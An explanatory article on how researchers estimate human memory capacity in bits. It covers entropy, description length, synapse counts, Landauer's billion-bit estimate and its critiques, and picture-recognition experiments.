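# Estimates of human memory capacity and their use in arguments about AI

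## What does it mean to measure a memory in bits?

Estimates of human memory capacity are attempts to state how much information a human brain holds, in the units used for computer storage. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have published such estimates since the mid-twentieth century. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used them to forecast when machines will match humans and to compare brains with language models. The estimates also appear in arguments about how complicated human values are.

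Published estimates of human memory capacity vary widely. One of the lowest for a whole memory is about a billion (10⁹) bits, or 125 megabytes, which is less than many phone apps take up. Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, derived it in 1986 from people's scores on memory tests. The highest commonly cited figure, 10²⁰ bits, is a hundred billion times as large. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann.

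The estimates differ partly because we don't know enough about the brain, but mostly because people count different things and report them all in bits.

### Bits and entropy

A bit is the information someone gains by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Suppose a friend has picked one of eight cards at random and will answer only yes or no. Asking whether the card is among the first four leaves four candidates, a second such question leaves two, and a third identifies the card. A choice among eight equally likely options is therefore 3 bits. In general, a choice among N equally likely options is log₂ N bits, and each doubling of the options adds one bit.

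Real possibilities are seldom equally likely. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, handled this by letting the information in an outcome depend on how surprising it is: an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Take a reader who has reached the words "she sealed the envelope and stuck on a" and gives even odds to "stamp". If the next word is indeed "stamp", the reader has learned 1 bit. A word to which the reader gave one chance in a thousand would have carried about 10 bits. Shannon's entropy is the average of these values over everything that might have come next, each weighted by its probability:

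H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss. Fractions of a bit are legitimate because the bit is a unit of measurement, like the centimetre. *Information, Entropy, Life, and the Universe* makes this point against popular books that treat the bit as the smallest possible amount of information.

The more predictable a text is, the fewer bits each letter carries. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every position, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. In actual printed English, each letter carries between 1.0 and 1.5 bits, according to *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*, because the preceding letters make the next one much easier to predict. At 1.3 bits a letter, a page of 2,000 letters carries about 2,600 bits, compared with about 9,400 at 4.7 bits a letter.

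Memory researchers have to take the same discount. Someone who can rebuild half of a sentence from a general knowledge of English needs to have stored only the other half, and a test that credited the whole sentence to memory would overstate what the person had kept. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, build the discount into their definition. For them the information that a learner acquires is the uncertainty before learning minus the uncertainty after it:

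ΔH = H[R] − H[R|D]

Here R is the thing to be learned and D is the experience it is learned from. If a student considers eight answers equally likely before a lecture and only two equally likely afterwards, her uncertainty has fallen from 3 bits to 1. She has gained 2 bits of information, even though she still doesn't know the answer.

A weakness of this definition is that someone must decide what options the learner had at the start. If the student had begun with sixteen plausible answers, the same lecture would have provided 3 bits. The starting options are obvious for an eight-way multiple-choice question, but for the meaning of a word or the look of a face, the researcher has to choose them, and the total depends on that choice.

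### Description length

Entropy also requires probabilities, and sometimes there are no sensible ones to use. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov thought that Shannon's definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he couldn't see how to apply it to the information in a novel. There is no obvious population of novels from which *Anna Karenina* was drawn at random. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) sets out the alternative that Kolmogorov and two others developed independently in the 1960s. An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program in a chosen programming language that produces the object and then halts.

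A string of a million characters that alternates 0 and 1 has a tiny description length, because one line of code prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The first million digits of π look random, but they also have a short description length, because a short program prints them all. An estimate based only on digit frequencies would assign each digit about 3.32 bits, the full amount for a choice among ten equally likely options.

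A source's entropy can also be much lower than the description length of its messages. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complicated the messages are. If a sender will transmit either the whole of *Middlemarch* or the whole of *Moby-Dick*, and the receiver owns both, one bit is enough to identify the book. If the receiver owned neither, the sender would need something like a million bits or more. On average, though, the description length of a source's messages is close to the source's entropy, provided that a short program can compute the source's probabilities.

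Two features of description length complicate applying it to a mind. It depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Also, no general procedure can find the shortest program, so the size of a compressed file is only an upper limit.

The number of bits also depends on what the describer is already given, as with the novels on the shelf. The essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* asks how many further bits it would take to turn a description of an average human brain into a description of one particular person. That number could be far smaller than the number needed to describe the same brain from scratch, and either could reasonably be called "the information in a person".

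### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron, or nerve cell, signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. Experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, so neuroscientists mostly look to synapses for the physical trace of long-term memory. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) gives round numbers of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses for the human brain.

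A parameter is an adjustable number in an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. Training adjusts the parameters somewhat as experience adjusts synapses. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* quotes a remark in which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton counts the brain's synapses as its parameters.

Converting a count of synapses into bits also requires an estimate of how many different strengths a synapse can reliably have. From electron-microscope images of rat brain tissue, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated at least 26 strengths, which corresponds to about 4.7 bits per synapse. A letter of the alphabet also has 26 possible values, but it carries 4.7 bits only if every letter is equally likely and independent of its neighbours. English text carries far less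 than that per letter, and the brain may also store less than 4.7 bits per synapse. *Information storage in the brain*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists among its caveats that synapses do not appear to be entirely independent and that not all of them appear to store information.

All of these estimates concern long-term memory, the store of facts, events and skills that lasts for days or decades. Working memory is the small set of items that a person keeps in mind while using them, such as a phone number about to be dialled. *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* reports that it holds about four to seven unrelated items in sequence. Merkle points out that Landauer's estimate of a billion bits leaves out working memory, but this hardly matters because seven random digits come to about 23 bits. Merkle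 also notes that Landauer did not measure the learning of physical skills such as riding a bicycle, which looks like the more serious gap.

### Three quantities in one unit

Most confusion about the size of human memory comes from running together three quantities.

*Functional content* is the learned information that tests show a person retains. Landauer's billion bits is an estimate of functional content. *Synaptic capacity* is the information that the distinguishable states of all the brain's synapses could represent. Researchers estimate it by multiplying the number of synapses by the number of bits per synapse. *Retrievable capacity* is the part of synaptic capacity that a network can store and read back through its own activity.

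Retrievable capacity is the least familiar of these, and Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014) explain why it needs its own name in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*. An ideal observer who could inspect every synapse directly would recover everything the synapses' states encode, but the brain has to retrieve memories by sending spikes through the same synapses that store them. Many memories overlap in those synapses, and past a certain load the output becomes too garbled to use. Single synapses are also noisy. Bartol and colleagues calculate that one spike is far too unreliable to reveal a synapse's strength, and that the precision they observed implies averaging over many spikes, which can take minutes.

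A computer disk illustrates how the quantities are related. A disk could have room for a terabyte (10¹² bytes) but a read head so unreliable that the drive writes every file a thousand times and returns whatever most of the copies agree on. Suppose only one file, a megabyte long, has been saved on it. Counting the magnetic spots under a microscope would give a terabyte. Saving new files until the drive ran out of room would give a gigabyte. Opening everything saved on the disk would give a megabyte. All three measurements would be correct, although the first is a million times the last.

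Anatomists estimate memory capacity by counting synapses, and psychologists estimate it by running memory tests. Theorists study how much model networks can store before they fail, since nobody can fill up a living brain to find its limit. A memory test covers only what the experimenter chooses to test, so it can miss other things the person remembers.

The gap between the technician's figure and the visitor's is about as wide for the brain as it is in the example. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, a 2026 review, repeats an upper bound on capacity of 10¹⁴ synapses at about 5 bits each, or 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, which is half a million times Landauer's figure. The brain is highly redundant, as Merkle says, and a good deal of its wiring presumably serves seeing and moving, which memory tests barely touch, so the difference is not a measure of unused capacity. No one can yet settle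 the matter by measuring how much information the wiring stores. According to *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, a theoretical paper from 2025, a well-established theory existed for the information in a network's firing, but no framework existed for the information in its connections. The paper offers a first one, for a simple type of model network.

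If memories are stored only in synapses, functional content cannot exceed retrievable capacity, which cannot exceed synaptic capacity. But *Graceful forgetting* lists other places where the brain might keep information, including the rewiring of connections, separate compartments within a neuron's branches, and even DNA or RNA. It says these could hold much more than a count of neurons and synapses suggests.

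### The main estimates

The table gives the headline figures in bits, smallest first. Alan Turing reported in 1950 that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, in a passage that *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes. AI Impacts (2015) gave a best guess of 10 to 100 terabytes, deferring to what a journalist had described as the usual view among computational neuroscientists. Its own count of synapses, at one byte each, would have given 180 to 320 terabytes. The often-repeated figure of a petabyte, or a quadrillion bytes, comes from Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, which based it on the work of Bartol and colleagues. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) have since estimated slightly less information per synapse than that earlier work did.

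| Source | Year | Figure in bits | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samavat and colleagues | 2024 | 4.1 to 4.59 | Capacity of one synapse |
| Bartol and colleagues | 2015 | 4.7 | Capacity of one synapse |
| Mollica and Piantadosi | 2019 | 1.25 × 10⁷ | What an adult has learned about English |
| Thomas Landauer | 1986 | about 10⁹ | Functional content |
| Alan Turing, reporting others | 1950 | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ | "Storage capacity", of no stated kind |
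| AI Impacts | 2015 | 8 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹⁴ | Synaptic capacity |
| *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* | 2026 | about 5 × 10¹⁴ | Synaptic capacity, as an upper bound |
| Scientific American | 2016 | about 8 × 10¹⁵ | Synaptic capacity |
| John von Neumann | 1958 | about 10²⁰ | Lifetime input, with nothing forgotten |

No row gives the retrievable capacity of a whole human brain. Theorists usually work that out per synapse, for idealised networks.

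Von Neumann's figure of 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits measures how much information arrives at the nerve cells, which is different from any of the three quantities. He supposed that each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells takes in about 14 bits a second for sixty years, and that the brain never truly erases anything. The figure is an estimate of storage only if everything that arrives stays. Merkle thought it almost certainly too high, and it looks high even as a measure of what arrives from outside. The 2026 review cites an estimate of 1.6 × 10⁹ bits a second for the cones, the colour-sensitive cells, of one eye. At that rate, an eye that never closed would take in about 3 × 10¹⁸ bits in sixty years, roughly a hundredth of von Neumann's total.

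*Graceful forgetting* still takes seriously the idea that a brain might keep every bit of its sensory input, and accepts that limited space is not enough reason to dismiss it. The paper's other objections are that someone with such a memory would have to search all of it to find anything, and that most memories from the remote past would no longer be relevant.

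## How did Thomas Landauer arrive at a billion bits?

Landauer's 1986 paper, *How Much Do People Remember?*, set out to estimate how much an ordinary adult has kept from a lifetime of experience. He went about it in two ways. He worked out how fast information enters long-term memory while people read or look at pictures, and multiplied by the length of a life. He also estimated how much a person has to know in order to use words the way people do. His results were:

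| Calculation | Intake (bits per second) | Share of the store lost per second | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated reading, summed over 70 years | 1.2 | none | 1.8 × 10⁹ |
| Picture recognition, summed over 70 years | 2.3 | none | 3.4 × 10⁹ |
| Intake with forgetting, level finally reached | 2.0 | 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁹ |
| Intake with forgetting, after 70 years | 2.0 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁹ |
| Knowledge needed for word use, across 15 domains | – | – | 0.5 × 10⁹ |

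The highest total is about seven times the lowest, and Landauer summarized them as around 10⁹ bits. He wanted only an order of magnitude, which he thought was enough for questions such as how much a robot would need to know to match a person.

The intake rates come from experiments by Landauer and other psychologists. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music, and the experimenters tested them minutes to days later. Merkle points out that the tests were sensitive. Many used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, on which even a vague memory helps. Guessing helps too, so the experimenters often gave the same test to people who had never seen or heard the material. Landauer took the difference between the two groups as the amount remembered and divided it by the study time to get bits per second.

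### Reading

In the reading experiment, people tried to supply words that were missing at random from a passage of prose. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, reports that people who had never seen the passage found the right word 48% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had already read it in full.

To turn this into bits, Landauer treated the two percentages as probabilities. If reading the passage raises the probability of the right word from 0.48 to 0.63, the reader has gained

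log₂(1/0.48) − log₂(1/0.63) = log₂(0.63/0.48) ≈ 0.4 bits per word.

The 48% corrects for guessing, since people can achieve it from their knowledge of English and the surrounding sentences, without any memory of the passage. Landauer then multiplied by the readers' measured speed. His result of 1.2 bits a second implies three words a second, or 180 a minute, a fairly unhurried pace.

Smith is scathing about memory research in general. He rates Landauer far above other memory researchers for using bits at all, but thinks he made a serious mistake here. Landauer's formula is right only if all the missing words are about equally hard to guess, which isn't true of real prose. Suppose that out of 100 gaps, 48 are obvious to anyone and the other 52 are nearly impossible to guess, with a thousand plausible words for each. Someone who hasn't read the passage scores 48, and someone who has read it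 and remembers 15 of the hard words scores 63. Remembering each of those 15 words takes about 10 bits, so the reader has retained about 150 bits, or 1.5 per gap. Landauer's formula would give about 39 bits for the same two scores.

Smith's own correction comes to the same 1.5 bits per word, or 4.5 bits a second. He raises it to 6 because the harder words are probably the longer ones. This is also a rough guess. If reading mostly helped people with words they could half guess anyway, the true gain would be much closer to Landauer's 0.4 bits per word.

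Smith also objects that people could see the text on both sides of each gap, which limits what the test can detect. Suppose a story mentions its main character, Count Orlov, by name twenty times. Anyone who has read the story will remember the name. But if the experimenter blanks out one appearance, a person who has never read the story can fill the gap by looking at the other nineteen. The two groups score the same, so the test doesn't detect that readers learned who the story is about. The same problem applies to anything a passage repeats, which is likely to include its main points.

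Smith recommends gambling as a better method. Readers bet real money on what comes next, and how they divide it shows the probability they assign to each possibility. Someone who puts an eighth of her money on the right word is 3 bits short of certainty. If people who had read a passage earlier and people who hadn't both bet on its words, the difference in their losses would measure how much information the first group had retained, whether the words were easy or hard. Smith cites a gambling experiment, though not on memory, that estimated the information in English text at 1.3 bits per letter, about seven times what Landauer's scoring implies for similar prose.

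### Pictures

In a picture-recognition experiment, people look through a long series of pictures and later have to tell them apart from new ones. The difficulty is deciding how many bits of memory a correct answer represents. A photograph file may take up millions of bits, but a person can recognize the photograph without remembering all of them.

According to Mollica and Piantadosi, Landauer imagined that memory stores each picture as a random code. He then asked how long the codes must be to produce people's actual scores. Short codes would cause many mistakes, because a new picture would often have the same code as an old one and seem familiar.

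An invented example shows how the calculation can go. Suppose someone studies 1,000 pictures and stores a 13-bit code for each. There are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible codes. The chance that a new picture shares its code with at least one of the studied pictures is

1 − (1 − 1/8192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.115.

The experimenter shows an old picture next to a new one and asks which is old. About 88.5% of the time, only the old picture seems familiar, and the person gets it right. The rest of the time, both seem familiar, and the person has to guess and is wrong half the time. The expected score is therefore about 94%. An experimenter who observes that score can work backwards to conclude that each picture left about 13 bits in memory. The calculation already accounts for guessing, so it needs no separate correction.

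Landauer's estimates ranged from 10 to 14 bits per picture. At his rate of 2.3 bits a second, 13 bits would take five to six seconds of viewing.

The estimate of bits per picture depends on how many pictures are in the test. A score of 94% would require codes of less than 10 bits with 100 pictures, but more than 16 bits with 10,000. The method therefore gives the shortest code needed for that test, and the person may have stored much more.

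The estimate could also be too high. A list of 1,000 codes of 13 bits each takes up 13,000 bits, but some of those bits record the order of the list, which people don't need to say whether a picture is old or new. The codes can be arranged in 1,000! ways, so the order accounts for log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8.5 bits per picture. An efficient record of which codes are on the list would need only about 4.5 bits per picture. If recognition were all that people could do with their memories of pictures, the intake rate would drop from 2.3 bits a second to about 0.8. People can often describe a picture or say when they saw it, so the lower rate underestimates everything they kept, but the recognition scores alone don't establish 2.3 bits a second.

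### A lifetime at laboratory rates

The step from seconds to a lifetime is just multiplication. Seventy years of 16 waking hours a day comes to

70 × 365.25 × 16 × 3,600 ≈ 1.47 × 10⁹ seconds.

This gives 1.8 × 10⁹ bits (about 220 megabytes) at 1.2 bits a second, and 3.4 × 10⁹ bits (about 420 megabytes) at 2.3 bits a second.

Landauer's calculation assumes that people take in information at the laboratory rate during every waking second from birth to age 70. That seems doubtful, because the readers in the experiment were concentrating on a text they had never seen, and participants in recognition experiments see a new picture every few seconds. In ordinary life, people spend much of their time washing up, commuting and looking at the same rooms and faces.

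The repetition matters because someone who reads the same leaflet twice doesn't learn twice as much from it. Landauer subtracted what the readers could already have worked out, so 1.2 bits a second is a rate for new material. The lifetime totals therefore depend on how much new material people meet, which the experiments didn't measure. If people meet four hours' worth in a typical day, the totals fall to between 0.4 and 0.9 × 10⁹ bits, and if they meet only one hour's worth, to between 0.1 and 0.2 × 10⁹.

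The worry that people in laboratories remember more because they are trying to may be less serious. In Kuhbandner (2020), *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, people read a 32-page book chapter of 3,772 words once, without knowing that a test would follow. Kuhbandner tested them right after they read it and again a week later, asking exactly which word had appeared at particular places in the text. He concluded that they had stored long-lasting memories of the actual wording without being aware of it. So people seem to take in details of a text even when they have no reason to memorise it. At Landauer's 0.4 bits a word, each reader would have retained about 1,500 bits from the chapter.

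The total leaves out some things that would raise it. The experiments measured one kind of material at a time, but someone at a dinner party listens, looks and tastes all at once, and may later remember what she was thinking as well. The total also excludes physical skills and perceptual learning such as telling one wine from another. These would be hard to include. To score a missing word in bits, an experimenter needs to know what other words might have gone there and how likely each was. For a skill such as balancing a bicycle, there is no obvious list of the other things the learner's body might have come to do, and the number of bits would depend on how someone drew up the list.

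### Forgetting

The sums so far treat everything that enters long-term memory as permanent. Landauer also tried a model in which memories fade. Let B be the number of bits in the store, r the intake rate, and k the fraction of the store that a person loses each second. Then

dB/dt = r − kB.

Landauer took the intake rate, r, as 2.0 bits a second and the loss rate, k, as 10⁻⁹ a second, so one of every billion stored bits disappears each second. A person with a billion stored bits gains two bits and loses one every second, so the store grows. At two billion bits, losses also reach two bits a second, and the store levels off at r/k, or 2 × 10⁹ bits.

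Nobody lives long enough to reach that level. For someone who starts with an empty store, the solution is

B(t) = (r/k)(1 − e^(−kt)).

After 1.47 × 10⁹ waking seconds, the bracket equals 0.77 and the store holds about 1.5 × 10⁹ bits, slightly more than the 1.4 × 10⁹ in Landauer's table. Rounding could explain the difference, because a loss rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ would lower the result to 1.4 × 10⁹. If people also forget while they sleep, so that losses continue for 24 hours a day and intake for only 16, the model gives about 1.2 × 10⁹ bits.

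Smith slightly garbles this step. In his account, Landauer reaches 2 × 10⁹ bits by adding up 2 bits a second over 70 years without any loss, and then halves the result to allow for forgetting. But 2 bits a second over that time comes to 2.9 × 10⁹ bits, and half of that is about 1.5 × 10⁹, which agrees with the model.

The loss rate is the weakest number in the calculation, and according to Smith, Landauer admitted he was uncomfortable with how crude it was. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per second, people would lose about 3% of their store in a year and half of it in 22 years. That is too slow for the first few days after reading an article, when most people forget a good part of it, though it might be reasonable for memories that have already lasted a long time. Some of the tests behind the intake rates took place only minutes after study, so they probably counted a lot of information that people forgot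 within the week.

A constant loss rate also implies that forgetting follows an exponential curve, on which memories of every age fade at the same proportional rate. In *The form of the forgetting curve and the fate of memories*, Averell and Heathcote note that psychologists have argued about the curve's shape for more than a century. They tried to settle the question by testing the same people repeatedly from one minute to 28 days after study. That is a long experiment for the field, but Landauer's model covers a period about 900 times as long.

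The main alternative to the exponential is a power function, in which forgetting is fast at first, then increasingly slow. It has fitted the data better in several experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that the fraction of a memory left after t hours is t^(−0.1), relative to what a test would show after one hour. About 60% would be left after a week, 40% after a year, and 26% after 70 years. Storing two bits a second over a lifetime would then leave about 0.9 × 10⁹ bits. With an exponent of −0.2, forgetting would be faster and about 0.26 × 10⁹ bits would be left. On either curve, the amount stored would never level off, so the figure of 2 × 10⁹ would have no special meaning.

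### The knowledge behind words

The people who had never read the test passage still guessed 48% of the missing words because they already knew a great deal about English and about the world. Landauer's remaining estimate concerns this kind of knowledge and doesn't involve an intake rate.

According to Mollica and Piantadosi, Landauer started by using a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew. Such studies test people on a sample of dictionary entries and scale up the result. Someone who knows 30 of 100 random words, for example, presumably knows about 30% of the dictionary. Landauer calculated that storing the sound of each word would take about 30 to 50 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate only about 10 bits, because the sounds of English words follow patterns that a speaker needs to learn only once.

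Guessing could not be subtracted out here because there was no comparison group of similar students who had never encountered English. The result depends on how strictly the test checks that a student knows a word.

The sounds make up only a small part of the estimate. To use the word "canary", a person has to know that canaries are birds, that they are yellow, that they sing, and that miners once took them underground. Landauer represented this knowledge as a semantic network, in which each concept has links to others. His total of 0.5 × 10⁹ bits over 15 domains is about 33 million bits per domain. A network of 100,000 concepts with 20 links each would need about that many, because it would have two million links and each takes about 17 bits to pick out its target among 100,000 concepts.

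A figure of tens of millions of bits for the knowledge of words looks reasonable compared with Mollica and Piantadosi's 12.5 million for English. The factor of 15 is harder to defend because it assumes that a person's knowledge divides into domains and that each needs a network of about the same size. A dictionary study can't establish either assumption. With 5 domains the total would be 0.17 × 10⁹ bits, and with 50 it would be 1.7 × 10⁹. The estimate also covers only general knowledge and leaves out most of what people remember about their own lives, such as who came to a particular wedding, so it ought to be lower than the totals from lifetime intake.

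### How much does the agreement prove?

Landauer's estimates all came out at roughly the same order of magnitude, which is a large part of their appeal. Merkle calls the results fairly robust because they draw on many experiments by many experimenters. He reports that people remembered "very nearly two bits per second" whatever the material.

The regularity is striking, although "very nearly two" is a loose description of results that include 1.2. Combining many experiments protects the estimate against a mistake in any one of them, but not against assumptions they all share. Four of the five totals start from an intake rate of one to two bits a second, measured over short periods of study. Three of them then multiply by the same 1.5 billion waking seconds, or run the forgetting model for that long. If ordinary life supplies new material at a tenth of the laboratory rate, all four totals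 are ten times too high, even though they agree with each other.

Only the word-knowledge estimate is independent of the intake rates, so its agreement with the others is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other. But it depends on a multiplier of 15 that nobody has measured. It suggests that people know something like hundreds of millions of bits, and it would be hard to get a more precise figure from it.

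The known problems suggest errors in both directions. Uneven word difficulty, the repeated facts that the reading test misses, and the omission of skills all suggest that a billion bits is too low. Smith's corrected figure is about 10¹⁰, which is what 6 bits a second would produce over a lifetime with little forgetting. Repetitive days, rapid early forgetting and the generous scoring of pictures suggest that a billion bits is too high, and together they could lower the estimate to around 10⁸. The evidence seems compatible with anything from 10⁸ to 10¹⁰. Landauer's figure is in the middle of that range and remains a sensible single guess at functional content.

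### Hunter's objection and Landauer's reply

Two years after publishing Landauer's paper, the journal *Cognitive Science* printed a critique by the computer scientist Lawrence Hunter, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), which opens with "Landauer's estimate is deeply flawed." Smith thinks poorly of the critique, partly because Hunter raised none of Smith's own objections about information theory. Landauer's reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), appeared in the same issue.

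Hunter's title refers to capacities, but Landauer replied that he had estimated only functional content. His methods support this, since none of the experiments was designed to fill anyone's memory, and so none could have found a limit.

In the forgetting model, memory levels off at 2 × 10⁹ bits because losses catch up with intake, not because it has reached a limit. Someone who took in 4 bits a second and forgot at the same proportional rate would level off at 4 × 10⁹ bits.

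The tests also can't measure how much of the brain's storage each remembered bit takes up. Smith points out that a brain might use ten bits of physical storage for every bit that helps someone fill in a missing word. This fits Landauer's own speculation that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has much more hardware than it needs to hold the information. His estimate of a billion bits therefore can't be used to work out how much hardware a machine would need to learn the same things in the same way.

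Later writers haven't always distinguished content from capacity. A teaching slide titled *Long-Term Memory* cites Landauer's 1986 paper for a capacity of 1,000 billion to 1,000,000 billion bits. That is a thousand to a million times his estimate, and much closer to the figures people get by counting synapses.

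## How much do people retain in picture, recall and memory-contest experiments?

Landauer based one of his intake rates, 2.3 bits a second, on how well people recognize pictures. The most famous picture-recognition experiment used 10,000 photographs, and writers often cite it as evidence that human memory is practically unlimited. People do recognize a very large number of pictures, but converting that number into bits is harder than it seems.

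### Ten thousand photographs

Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed groups of students series of snapshots, once each, for five seconds. Five students saw the longest series, which had 10,000 pictures, at a rate of 2,000 a day for five days. Right after the last session, they looked at 160 pairs, each with one picture from the series and one new one, and wrote down which looked more familiar. They made 27.2 errors on average, which means they were right 83% of the time.

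A person who remembered nothing would get half the pairs right by guessing. Standing assumed that for every wrong guess there was a lucky one, so he doubled the errors to estimate how many pairs people had guessed. That leaves 105.6 remembered pairs out of 160, or 66%, and 66% of 10,000 pictures is 6,600.

This is a projection from a small sample. Another group of five saw 4,000 pictures and retained an estimated 62% of them, a smaller share than the group that saw 10,000. Results evidently vary a good deal between small groups of students.

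People generally retained more pictures from longer series. The trend was steepest for striking pictures, such as one of a crashed plane. When people saw ten times as many of these, they remembered about 9.3 times as many. Standing extrapolated this trend to calculate that people shown a million pictures would retain 731,400, but that is a thousand times as many pictures as in his longest series of striking ones. He also tried the five days of viewing himself and found it "extremely gruelling and unpleasant", so fatigue may explain some of the losses in the long series.

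Two pigeons reached a limit on how many pictures they could remember. Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) trained them to give a particular response to each picture, and kept adding pictures. By the end, one bird was right 73% of the time on more than 1,800 pictures and the other 76% of the time on more than 1,600. After correcting for guessing, the researchers estimated that each bird had about 830 pictures in memory. That number stayed flat for the last six months, even though the birds went on learning new pictures. In Standing's experiment, the number of pictures people remembered never leveled off, so his results give a minimum for people but no maximum.

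### What 83% correct is worth in bits

In a thought experiment, a spy carries a message across a border in her memory. The sender and the receiver each have the same 10,000 pairs of photographs. For each pair, the sender shows her the left picture to encode a 0 or the right picture to encode a 1. To read the message, the receiver shows her both pictures in each pair, and she points to the familiar one.

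If she never made a mistake, she could carry 10,000 bits. If she is right 83% of the time, each answer carries

1 − [0.83 log₂(1/0.83) + 0.17 log₂(1/0.17)] ≈ 1 − 0.66 = 0.34 bits.

The total is about 3,400 bits, or 430 bytes, enough for a few sentences of plain text. The same calculation applies to 10,000 yes-or-no answers if wrong yeses are as common as wrong noes. Most of the capacity is used for error correction, because the receiver can't tell which answers are wrong. A spy who always knew when she was guessing could carry 6,600 bits. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* puts the limit for Standing's experiment at 5.8 kilobits, which is more than the answers alone could carry at this accuracy.

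The spy has to remember much more than 3,400 bits to give those answers. A doorman at a wedding tells each arrival yes or no, which is at most one bit, but his guest list has to contain whole names because he doesn't know which strangers will turn up.

Landauer's model of random codes gives an idea of how long the "names" must be. In the model, a score of 83% means that a new picture seems familiar about 34% of the time, and people then guess. With 10,000 pictures in memory, that rate implies about 24,000 possible codes, or 14.6 bits per picture. The whole list takes 146,000 bits, 43 times what the spy can deliver. Storing the list efficiently, without its order, would still take about 22,000 bits.

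These numbers are easy to confuse because they come from the same score and have the same unit. The 3,400 bits are the information someone else can get from the spy by using her sense of familiarity. The 22,000 or 146,000 bits are the amount a store of a particular design must hold for her to score that well. Her memories could take up more than any of these figures, because the test doesn't cover most of what is in a picture.

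Writers have made the mistake both when overestimating and when underestimating how much people remember. *Visual memory*, a review article, cites Standing to support the view that there is apparently "no limit to the amount of information" the visual system can store. Remembering a large number of pictures doesn't imply that, because each one might need only a few bits. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* concludes that recognition memory could store no more than a few kilobytes. That is about right for messages like the spy's, but it doesn't measure what people remember about the pictures.

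### Memory for detail

Standing's new pictures were random snapshots, so someone who remembered only "a dog on a beach" would usually choose correctly. Brady, Konkle and colleagues made the choice harder in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008). Fourteen people looked at pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each in a five-and-a-half-hour session. They knew to remember details, but not which objects would be tested or what the alternatives would be.

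People chose correctly 92.5% of the time when the alternative was an unrelated object, 87.6% when it was another object of the same type, such as a different bicycle, and 87.2% when it was the same object in a different state or pose. They also watched for repeats during the viewing, and caught about 80% of them even when more than a thousand other pictures had come in between.

Brady and colleagues applied Landauer's model and got 13.8 bits per object when the alternatives were unrelated. They added 2 bits for telling an object from others of its type and 2 more for its state, which makes 17.8. A two-bit record is crude, but it is enough to score well on these tests. It has four possible values, so a similar object matches it by chance only a quarter of the time. When it does, people guess and are wrong half the time, which produces a score of 87.5%. Brady and colleagues say that their result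 is not the true capacity of visual memory.

An intake of 17.8 bits in three seconds of viewing is a rate of 5.9 bits a second. That is over twice Landauer's rate for pictures, mostly because people had less time to look at each one.

Cunningham, Yassa and Egeth (2015), in *Massive memory revisited*, suspected that choosing between two pictures makes memory look better than it is. They compare it to a multiple-choice exam, where a student can find an answer they don't know by ruling out the others. They showed 28 people about a thousand pictures and then gave everyone two tests. When choosing between two pictures, people scored 88% if the pictures showed unrelated objects, 75% if they showed objects of the same type and 73% if they showed the same object in different states. When judging single pictures as old or new, they scored 53%, 35% and 34% respectively, after a correction for a bias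 towards answering "new".

The two sets of scores are on different scales, which makes the second look much worse. Someone who remembered nothing would score 50% on the pairs and 0% on the corrected single pictures. Standing's correction for guessing turns the scores on pairs into 76%, 50% and 46%. On that scale, people lose 34% to 39% of their score when the test requires detail, and Cunningham and colleagues report losses of 32% to 38% on single pictures. So after correction for guessing, the two tests give similar results for how much detail people remember. It is more surprising that these people did so much worse on detail than Brady's, even though they saw fewer than half as many pictures.

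Memory for pictures also depends heavily on whether they are meaningful. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful*, Roy Shoval, Nurit Gronau and Tal Makovski showed people more than 200 objects, either intact or slightly scrambled. People remembered the intact ones much better, even when there were more than 700 objects. When the researchers scrambled the objects completely, people remembered only a handful. Even with intact objects, people were poor at remembering whether a teapot had faced left or right.

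This suggests people store a picture partly by reference to things they already know. Someone who knows what teapots look like needs to store very little to remember that she saw one, just as a single bit can identify a novel the receiver already owns. She has no such knowledge to draw on for a fully scrambled teapot. The thousands of pictures in these experiments may therefore have added fairly little new information to the large amount people had already stored.

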